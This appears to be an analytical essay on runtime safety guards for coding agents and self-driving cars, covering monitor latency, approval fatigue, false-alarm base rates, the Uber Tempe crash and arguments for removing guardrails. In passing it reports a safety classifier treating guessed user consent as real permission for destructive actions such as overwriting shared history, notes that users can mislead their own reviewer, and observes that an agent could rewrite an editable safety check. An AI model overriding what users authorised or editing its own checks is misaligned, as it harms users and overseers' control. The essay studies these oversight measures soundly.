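Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and a guard checks each step before it takes effect. *VIGIL* cites an average of four to six seconds for an ordinary shell command in this kind of work. At five seconds a step, the task takes 250 seconds without a guard. The table shows each measured time multiplied by 50.

| Guard on every step | Time per step | Added to the task | Increase |
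|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search (*Autonomous Topology Mutation*) | 0.24 ms | 0.01 s | under 0.01% |
| Hand-written rules (*AgentSpec*) | 2.8 ms | 0.14 s | 0.06% |
| Small classifier (*Persona Guardrail*) | 25 ms | 1.3 s | 0.5% |
| Guard model that writes reasoning (*StepGuard*) | 0.6 s | 30 s | 12% |
| Language-model judge (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1.2 s | 60 s | 24% |
| Language-model judge (*AgentBouncer*) | 3.3 s | 165 s | 66% |

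If the firm will accept a 5% slowdown, safety checks can add 12.5 seconds to the whole task, or a quarter of a second per step. That is enough time to run dozens of coded checks or several small classifiers on every step, but too little for a judge.

A delay of a few milliseconds can matter in share trading, but nobody waiting for a coding agent would notice it. Delay from a judge matters more in driving, because a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 37 metres in 1.2 seconds.

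Averages also hide slow requests. The classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 milliseconds on average, but one request in a hundred took about 326 milliseconds or more. If slow requests occur independently, the chance of at least one such delay over 50 steps is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A delay of this length is harmless in a long coding task but more awkward for a voice assistant, where the user hears every pause.

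A product rarely needs the slowest guard on every step. *Agent-Sentry* first runs a small tree-based classifier and a lookup in a list of approved values, which together take under 10 milliseconds per task. It calls the judge only when they can't decide, which happened for 3.1% of actions. At that rate, the guard would add about two seconds to the 50-step task instead of 60. When the researchers replaced the classifier with hand-written rules, the judge handled 31% of actions, which would add about 19 seconds. A coded check therefore saves less time the more often it passes the decision to a model.

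The number of things to check matters just as much. *AgentBouncer* examines system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and coding tasks produced an average of 28,167 each. Sending every call to the judge would have taken 25.5 hours per task. A fixed list of 60 permitted kinds of access settled 96.7% of the decisions and stored earlier verdicts settled nearly all the rest, which left 7.8 judge calls per task. The fixed list makes the learned guard practical, but the average task still went from 60 seconds to 108. Judge calls account for only about 25 of the 48 extra seconds, so figures per check, like those in the table, may understate the full delay.

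Few such measurements exist. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no reported overhead figures for five of the six run-time monitoring systems it compared. It also found that none of the studies it covered measured the effect on total task time.

### Interruptions

A check that waits for a person is slower than any judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

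Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less attentive. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, which suggests that each harmless prompt makes the next one less useful.

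Users also found ways to avoid the prompts. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI saw the same thing with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of the company's internal users who had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python can delete files and send data over the internet, so such a rule permits nearly anything. The rule is also a non-learned component, and it made the product less safe because users wrote it to stop the interruptions.

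The two main ways to remove prompts without removing the protection are a sandbox, inside which most actions are safe enough to run without asking the user, and a learned guard that reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI uses both, and Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without approval. A second model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

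The learned reviewer cut the interruptions from 720 to three. The sandbox had already handled 93% of the actions, although some of those, such as reading a file, might not have needed a prompt anyway. If too many routine actions go to review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to fix the sandbox boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, also begins with fixed rules. It allows read-only tools, such as file search, and edits to files inside the user's project without review. A classifier reviews all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in up to two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

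Anthropic measured both stages on real and synthetic actions when the classifier ran on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but the guard then missed more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history.

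A later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Those commands were planted and clearly dangerous, so the miss rate on subtler mistakes may not have fallen to 11%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

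In OpenAI's sample, agents stopped at a rate of 3.6 times per 50-step task. If the user takes 30 seconds to notice and answer each time (an invented figure), the stops add 108 seconds to the task. A learned guard that needs 1.2 seconds per decision would add about four seconds. The guard is slower than a coded rule but faster than a person, and in Claude Code and Codex it replaced the person.

The two companies could have relied on the sandbox alone. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. This upkeep argument has some force for a tool that has to work with any project on any computer. A sandbox also can't determine whether a user who asked for a clean-up wanted a particular branch deleted. But a sandbox offers deterministic guarantees, which Trębacz and colleagues don't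 expect reviewers of this kind to provide. They also found cases in which someone could mislead their own reviewer into approving a command.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms if the danger it looks for is rare. Let r be the fraction of actions that are dangerous, h the fraction of dangerous actions that the guard blocks, and a the fraction of harmless actions that it blocks. The fraction of its blocks that are correct is

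r·h ÷ (r·h + (1 − r)·a).

Anthropic's two-stage figures give h = 0.83 and a = 0.004. The company doesn't report r, so the rates in this table are invented.

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks per million actions | False blocks per million actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

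In the last row, the guard classifies more than 99% of all actions correctly, but 49 of every 50 blocks stop a harmless action. Catching every dangerous action would raise the share of correct blocks only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the blocks to be correct, the guard would have to block about one harmless action in 12,000 instead of one in 250.

This puts pressure on the people who tune a guard. Nearly every block was a mistake, so nearly every complaint they receive is justified, and the easiest remedy is to make the guard less sensitive. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe choosing fewer false alarms for a model that reviews code at OpenAI, even though it would find somewhat fewer real bugs, because users bypass a check that is slow or noisy. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with its second stage.

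A guard whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having. Trębacz and colleagues value a warning as the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. If 2% of blocks are correct, a block is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is more than about 49 times the cost of checking plus 48 times the damage from a false alarm. Preventing the loss of a production database easily meets that standard if checking takes a minute of someone's time, but preventing a messy folder probably doesn't.

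How much a false block disrupts the user depends largely on the product's design. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a 50-step task in which the classifier reviewed every step would have about an 18% chance of at least one false block. If each one ended the session, few people would tolerate the guard. In auto mode, the agent is instead told that the action was refused and usually finds another route. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. *AgentBouncer* refuses single system calls, and many programs can continue after one is refused. It wrongly refused at least one system call during 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of all harmless tool calls failed because of the guard.

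Whether a guard is learned doesn't predict how many false blocks it produces. In the same tests, a set of hand-written rules blocked 25.9% of harmless tool calls, largely because one rule blocked every use of Python, and running Python is most of what a coding agent does. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier that checked each call, blocked 71.6%, including many calls that wrote files or ran scripts, so neither guard suited the job. On the household robot, Wang and colleagues found that hand-written rules interrupted 3.4% of safe instructions, while a guard whose rules came from a language model interrupted 91%.

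The base-rate problem arises when a guard has to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a command will destroy something the user wants to keep. A $100 refund limit avoids this problem because it checks only the refund amount, which is known. The shop may still want to pay some refunds above $100, but it can count those in its records before it sets the limit.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

The same arithmetic applies to cars in an extreme form. Suppose a car's software checks ten times a second whether to brake for something ahead. That is 36,000 checks an hour, almost none of them during a real emergency. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before the car brakes, but the car may then brake too late for a real obstacle. Uber took that risk when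 it suppressed braking in its self-driving test cars.

In late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that their cars had slowed sharply on clear roads. In February 2022, the agency opened an inquiry into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), describes the typical complaint, in which the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and identified no crashes.

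NHTSA's inquiry into phantom braking in Teslas doesn't support treating it as an example of an over-cautious safety rule, as people sometimes do. The braking happened only while the driver was using cruise control or one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. NHTSA distinguishes it from automatic emergency braking, a separate guard that stays active whether or not those systems are on. The agency didn't name a cause, and the published evidence isn't enough to establish one. Some of Tesla's data corresponded with the company's change in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone, and many drivers described sunny roads with shadows on them. Both details are consistent with a perception error, in which the software reacts to an object that isn't there. If that was the cause, even a perfectly written braking rule would have slowed the car.

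Tesla released two software updates targeting the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news of the inquiry itself, so the decline is an uncertain measure of how much the cars improved. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that NHTSA had closed the inquiry without requiring any action from Tesla. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

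## Demonstrations and launches

False alarms also count against a guard when a company shows its product to investors, journalists or its own chief executive. Viewers may well see a needless stop but will almost never see the accident the guard exists to prevent. A team preparing for an important demonstration therefore has a reason to make its guards less sensitive, even if that would make customers less safe.

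### What a few good rides can show

Suppose a self-driving car has a guard that brakes hard for obstacles. It brakes needlessly in 1 in 20 rides and prevents an accident in 1 in 10,000 rides (both figures are invented). If rides are independent and an event has probability p on each, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rides is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | Chance per ride | Chance of at least one in 20 demo rides | Expected number in a million rides |
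|---|---|---|---|
| Needless braking | 1 in 20 | 64% | 50,000 |
| Accident prevented | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 100 |

Turning the guard off before the demonstration removes a 64% chance of an embarrassing stop and adds a 0.2% chance of an accident. If the guard then stays off for a million customer rides, there will be about 100 accidents.

Brad Templeton argues in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (4brad, 2018) that people watching a demo will forgive one unnecessary stop but not three. They take little notice when the safety driver, the employee who supervises the car, steps in, because safety drivers do that at any sign of risk. A good safety driver can therefore make up for a missing safety component during a demo, and viewers may not notice even a rare emergency.

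A run of perfect rides is also weak evidence that a car is safe. If each ride fails with probability p, the chance of n perfect rides is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty perfect rides are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 perfect rides. These figures also assume that demo rides resemble ordinary ones, which is doubtful if the company picks the route and the weather.

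A company can make a demonstration fairer to the guard by staging an emergency, such as moving a dummy into a car's path on a test track. Viewers can then compare how the car behaves with and without the guard.

### Uber's preparations

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* summarises a New York Times report from the week after the crash. Employees were anxious to impress Khosrowshahi with a test ride planned for April 2018, but the cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by their safety drivers, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles between interventions in California. Uber also planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December, according to Fortune (2018).

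Khosrowshahi decided to keep the unit. According to CRETech's *Uber's Vision of Self-Driving Cars Begins to Blur*, a visit to Pittsburgh in spring 2018 changed his mind, so staff could reasonably have thought their jobs were at risk the previous winter.

Later that year, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of the unit and read internal emails and documents. In one document, from November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big public demonstration planned for the end of the year. This demonstration was separate from Khosrowshahi's ride. Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not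 the hard braking.

The engineers wrote in their email that the reason was safety, because sudden manoeuvres were risky if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final crash report, provides some support for this. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car, but the report doesn't give the number that followed sudden braking.

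The link to the demonstrations is an allegation. Insiders told Business Insider that senior leaders were preoccupied with giving Khosrowshahi a pleasant ride, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Other insiders thought the mistakes were less deliberate and happened because teams didn't know what the others were doing. The two-day gap suggests a connection, but the engineers could have been planning the change for weeks. The final crash report doesn't mention Khosrowshahi's ride.

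Both motives could have been at work, since unnecessary braking can cause a collision as well as annoy the passenger. Templeton's charitable reading in the 4brad post is that Uber's emergency braking produced too many false alarms to be usable. Leaving such a system off is defensible in a prototype if the safety driver is dependable. But Uber had switched from two operators per car to one in September and October 2017, so it was relying more on a single person just as it restricted what the car could do.

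Uber and its competitors made different choices about ride comfort. Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian but did not react* (2018) quotes a report by The Information that Uber wanted a comfortable ride, while passengers in Waymo and Cruise cars described sudden braking with no threat in sight. A passenger comparing the companies would probably have preferred Uber's smoother ride, but could not have told whether it was smoother because the software was better or because it ignored more.

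### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at that point. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
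| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her. |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins. |
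| 0.2 | The suppression ends. The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour. |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

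The one-second suppression applied whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it didn't warn her. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise, it slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it added the suppression because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The suppression is probably the change described in the engineers' email, or a later version of it, but neither account connects the two.

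The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring brake lag, suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles an hour if it had started braking within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

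The suppression was itself a non-learned component, and it worked as Uber's engineers intended. It kept the car from reacting to false alarms, but it endangered anyone the software recognised too late.

### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo had also fitted the car with separate safeguards, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving, but Uber had set them to shut down whenever its own software took control.

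NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two technical reasons, which Uber and Volvo confirmed. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real problems, but Uber had solved them by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority.

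Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and direction. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated braking also began at about 43 or 44 miles an hour, and the NTSB gives 43 as the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

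Volvo's system had to recognise pedestrians from radar and camera data, so it may have contained learned components, but the NTSB doesn't say. Its value in Tempe would have come from being independent of Uber's software, with its own sensors and braking decisions. The crash is therefore good evidence for keeping independent checks, but weaker evidence for hand-written rules.

Uber also removed the one-second suppression after the crash and allowed the car to brake hard even when it couldn't avoid an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 in Tempe, and had improved the rest of the software. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That software might also have saved her, but Uber didn't have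 it in March 2018, while Volvo's system was already in the car.

### The operator and Uber's management

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking.

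The investigators treated this as a predictable failure. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 4% per trip, but few people would feel that much danger after so many uneventful trips. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so a demonstration ride there would almost certainly have ended safely, whether or not the car could brake hard.

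The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. Investigators also listed two other contributing factors, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

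Uber said that switching from two operators per car to one let it put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made note-taking, the second person's job, easy enough for the driver to do. A spokesperson told Matousek that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB still concluded that the change had removed a layer of protection, since a second person could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

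Days before the crash, a manager also warned senior executives by email that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. The fleet's total test mileage had risen from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash, so hitting something every 15,000 miles would have meant doing so every day or two.

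### Tesla's livestream and investor pitches

Some demonstrations present the absence of hand-written rules as a selling point. In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which replaced most of the hand-written driving code with neural networks. The video lasted 45 minutes and drew 10.5 million viewers by X's count, according to 404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic*.

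Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Musk said no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at stop signs. Viewers also heard that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for explicit control and version 12 had basically none, which Musk called "mind-blowing".

The car made some mistakes that rules might have prevented. At one stop sign, it slowed down but rolled over the line. It had probably detected the sign, since it slowed, so a coded rule could have required a full stop. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said from the passenger seat that only 0.5% of people fully stop at stop signs. Incomplete stops had already been among the reasons for a Tesla recall that February, according to Fortune (2023).

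About 20 minutes into the drive, the car was waiting at a red light when the vehicles in the turning lane got a green arrow. The car started forward into their path, and Musk had to brake. A rule that holds the car at a red light might not have helped, because the software seems to have confused the two signals. The rule would probably have relied on the same perception system to identify which light applied to the car's lane.

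The livestream was still more informative than a polished promotional video because it showed these errors. Scanalyst's *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, "Nothing But Nets"* quotes a Reuters report on a 2016 Tesla video that showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one. A senior Tesla engineer testified that Tesla had staged the video and that the system couldn't do either.

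It is harder to show that investors reward companies for leaving rules out of their systems. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the journalist Timothy Lee wonders whether Tesla and Wayve, a British self-driving company, play down the separate parts of their systems "for marketing purposes". Both tell investors that they are doing something radically different from established companies like Waymo. Lee thinks this pitch helped Wayve raise $1 billion in 2024 and supported Tesla's share price.

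As evidence, Lee points to Wayve's diagram of its system, which looks like a single network but includes a "safety expert sub-system". Lee could find no details of what it does. Wayve has written elsewhere about training an "innate safety reflex", so the subsystem may be learned, and the diagram doesn't prove that Wayve is hiding hand-written rules. Investors could have had other reasons to back the company, such as its argument that one trained model adapts more easily to new cities.

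Waymo makes nearly the opposite pitch. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that building one large model "makes it very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Dolgov was defending Waymo's own design, but if he is right about getting started, companies without separate safety components can reach an impressive demo sooner and seek funding earlier. They would have that advantage even if investors didn't care whether the car contained rules.

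## The bitter-lesson argument against hand-written structure

Many engineers, as well as investors, like products with almost no hand-written rules because they believe that learning always outperforms hand-built structure in the end. They call this the bitter lesson, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The essay is about research methods and doesn't discuss safety, but some people who build AI products now use it to argue against parsers, validators and other guards.

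### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

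Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, search succeeded about 20 years later, combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to detect edges and simple shapes, but modern neural networks learn what to detect and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same filter across the whole image.

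In each field, researchers were competing to do a task better, and methods that used more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of how to do the task. Researchers weren't trying to improve the rules of the games. A chess program that finds better moves than any human still isn't allowed to move a rook diagonally, and more computation wouldn't improve that rule.

### The argument applied to guards

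The version that people use against guards has five premises, with the last doubling as the conclusion.

1. Building human knowledge into an AI system helps at first.
2. It later limits progress.
3. General methods that use more computation overtake it.
4. A safety rule is built-in knowledge of this kind.
5. So developers should remove safety rules now or soon.

Sutton states the first three premises as historical observations, while premises 4 and 5 are additions. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in theories about how minds work, including "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". A refund limit isn't such a theory. Sutton also gives no advice on when to remove anything from a working product, and claims only that built-in knowledge stops helping in the long run.

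Hyung Won Chung, an OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 lecture, *Stanford CS25*, that developers should add the structure they need now and remove it later. In his sketch of performance against computation, methods with more structure start higher but flatten out, and methods with less structure eventually pass them. The best amount of structure therefore depends on how much computation is currently available. Chung rejects starting with as little structure as possible, because that might need far more computation than anyone has. He thinks developers rarely remove structure later, since a researcher can publish a paper about a new component but gets little credit for deleting one. The lecture's examples are parts of the transformer, the neural-network design behind language models, and none of them is a safety check.

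Lance Martin followed this advice when rebuilding an open-source agent that researches a topic and writes a report. The first version, from late 2024, split every report into sections and had several model calls research and write them in parallel. Martin didn't let the model call tools, because models were still unreliable at it. Within months they had improved, and the fixed plan was limiting the agent. The next version could plan its own research but still wrote its sections in parallel, so the reports remained disjointed until Martin moved all the writing to a single final step. The agent then scored 43.5 on a public benchmark, placing it in the top ten. The outdated structure was a guess about how to write a good report, and the story fits the first three premises well, although Martin gives no score for the original version.

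Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate a web browser, makes the most direct attack on guards. Its co-founder Gregor Zunic writes in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* that current models "don't need your guardrails". Zunic objects that abstractions, including output parsers and verification layers, lock in assumptions about how intelligence should work.

In a sequel, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic describes deleting even the helper functions for clicking and typing, along with watchdog programs that detected browser crashes. About 600 lines of code remained, and the agent could rewrite some of them. When it needed to upload a file and found no function for that, it wrote one. This is a good argument against maintaining helper functions, and the watchdogs only helped the agent recover from crashes. But an agent could also rewrite a safety check in a file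 it can edit, so safety checks have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

In the first article, Zunic also tells developers to start with maximum freedom and "only then layer on safety, structure, and constraints", which is much less radical than the slogan. The company's own engineering is stricter still. In *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure*, Larsen Cundric (2026) explains that each Browser Use agent runs in its own virtual machine with no passwords or keys to outside services. A separate program, which the agent can't change, holds the credentials, makes requests for the agent and enforces a cap on costs. In a later article, *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Cundric calls the agents "untrusted" and describes a hard limit of eight hours per session.

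These controls protect the company's credentials and budget. They may do less for a user's data, because the virtual machine can still connect to public websites. *Browser Use*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of agent products, lists no technical guardrails and notes that a sandbox appears to be recommended but not required. Cundric describes the hosted service, but developers who run the open-source software themselves may not have the same protection.

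### What Vercel deleted

The web-hosting company Vercel has an internal agent called d0, which turns employees' questions into SQL database queries. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), engineers had given it 18 specialised tools because they expected the model to get lost in the database, combine tables wrongly or invent table names. They replaced these with two tools, one that runs commands in a sandbox to read the documentation and one that runs the SQL queries.

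| | 18 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

PromptLayer's *Get Out of the Model's Way* (2026) quotes the engineer, Andrew Qu, as saying that the result "re-iterated the bitter lesson of not trying to fight against the model's ability".

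Five queries are too few to show that accuracy improved. An agent that answers 80% of queries correctly would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The gains in speed and cost are large enough to take more seriously, but the averages are hard to interpret because the old agent took 100 steps on its worst query, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20. ZenML also suspects that Vercel moved to a better model at the same time, and points out that Vercel sells some of the products it used in the new design.

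In a follow-up test, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Ankur Goyal (2026) compared agents that answered questions about software projects. An agent with SQL got 100% right at first, while an agent with only bash, a general command line, got 52.7% and took nine times as long. Goyal's team and Vercel then fixed some slow commands and corrected five faulty answers in the test, which narrowed the gap considerably. The most reliable agent had both tools and checked its SQL results by searching the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. A structured interface was still useful for this kind of data, and Vercel's simplified agent had kept one.

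One of the deleted tools was a syntax validator. Judging by its name, it caught malformed queries, so removing it would waste time and perhaps lead to some wrong answers. Vercel kept the read-only schema, a more important restriction. According to the company's description of d0, the agent reaches its data through this schema, so no query the agent writes can alter or delete records. The engineers removed structure that guided how the model found an answer but kept limits on what it could do.

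### Knowledge and authority

These two kinds of structure are easy to confuse. For example, Anthropic's article on harness design counts guardrails as part of the harness and then discusses what developers can remove as models improve. Premise 4, that safety rules belong with the other structure, is true of some rules but not others, as three examples show.

A word-list toxicity filter fits the premise well. Its developers want to block abusive text, and the list is their guess at which words indicate abuse. The filter blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a process and misses an insult made of ordinary words. A model that reads the whole sentence can do better, and learned guards seem to follow Sutton's pattern. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, found that larger models within a family of guards were consistently better at detection. It also compared two guards built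 on the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the one trained on 2.8 million examples beat the one trained on 1.19 million. The two guards came from different developers, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

A spending limit is different because it records what somebody has authorised the agent to do. Browser Use itself provides an example in *Browser Use can now pay with your credit card using Stripe Link*, where Zunic describes how an agent buys something for a user. The agent submits the amount, merchant and item, and the user approves the purchase on a phone. Link, the payment service, then issues a virtual card for that purchase only. The agent can't approve its own request. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* adds that controls on the payment credential can include amount, currency and merchant. Stripe uses single-use cards in the same way for Muse, Meta's personal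 agent.

A future model might predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a user would approve a purchase. That would make it a better shopper, but it still wouldn't have the user's agreement, just as a bank clerk who knows a customer's habits perfectly still can't move the customer's money without being asked. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its Claude Code classifier came from treating predicted agreement as actual agreement.

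This doesn't yet show that code should enforce the limit, since the firm could tell the model the limit and rely on it to comply. But once a person has chosen a limit of $100, no amount of computation can improve on a line of code that tests whether 140 is more than 100, because that comparison is already exact. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that learned guards reduce the chance of a violation but can't guarantee that an agent will never commit one, because language models are probabilistic. Making the model deterministic wouldn't guarantee it either, since a reworded request could still get a different answer.

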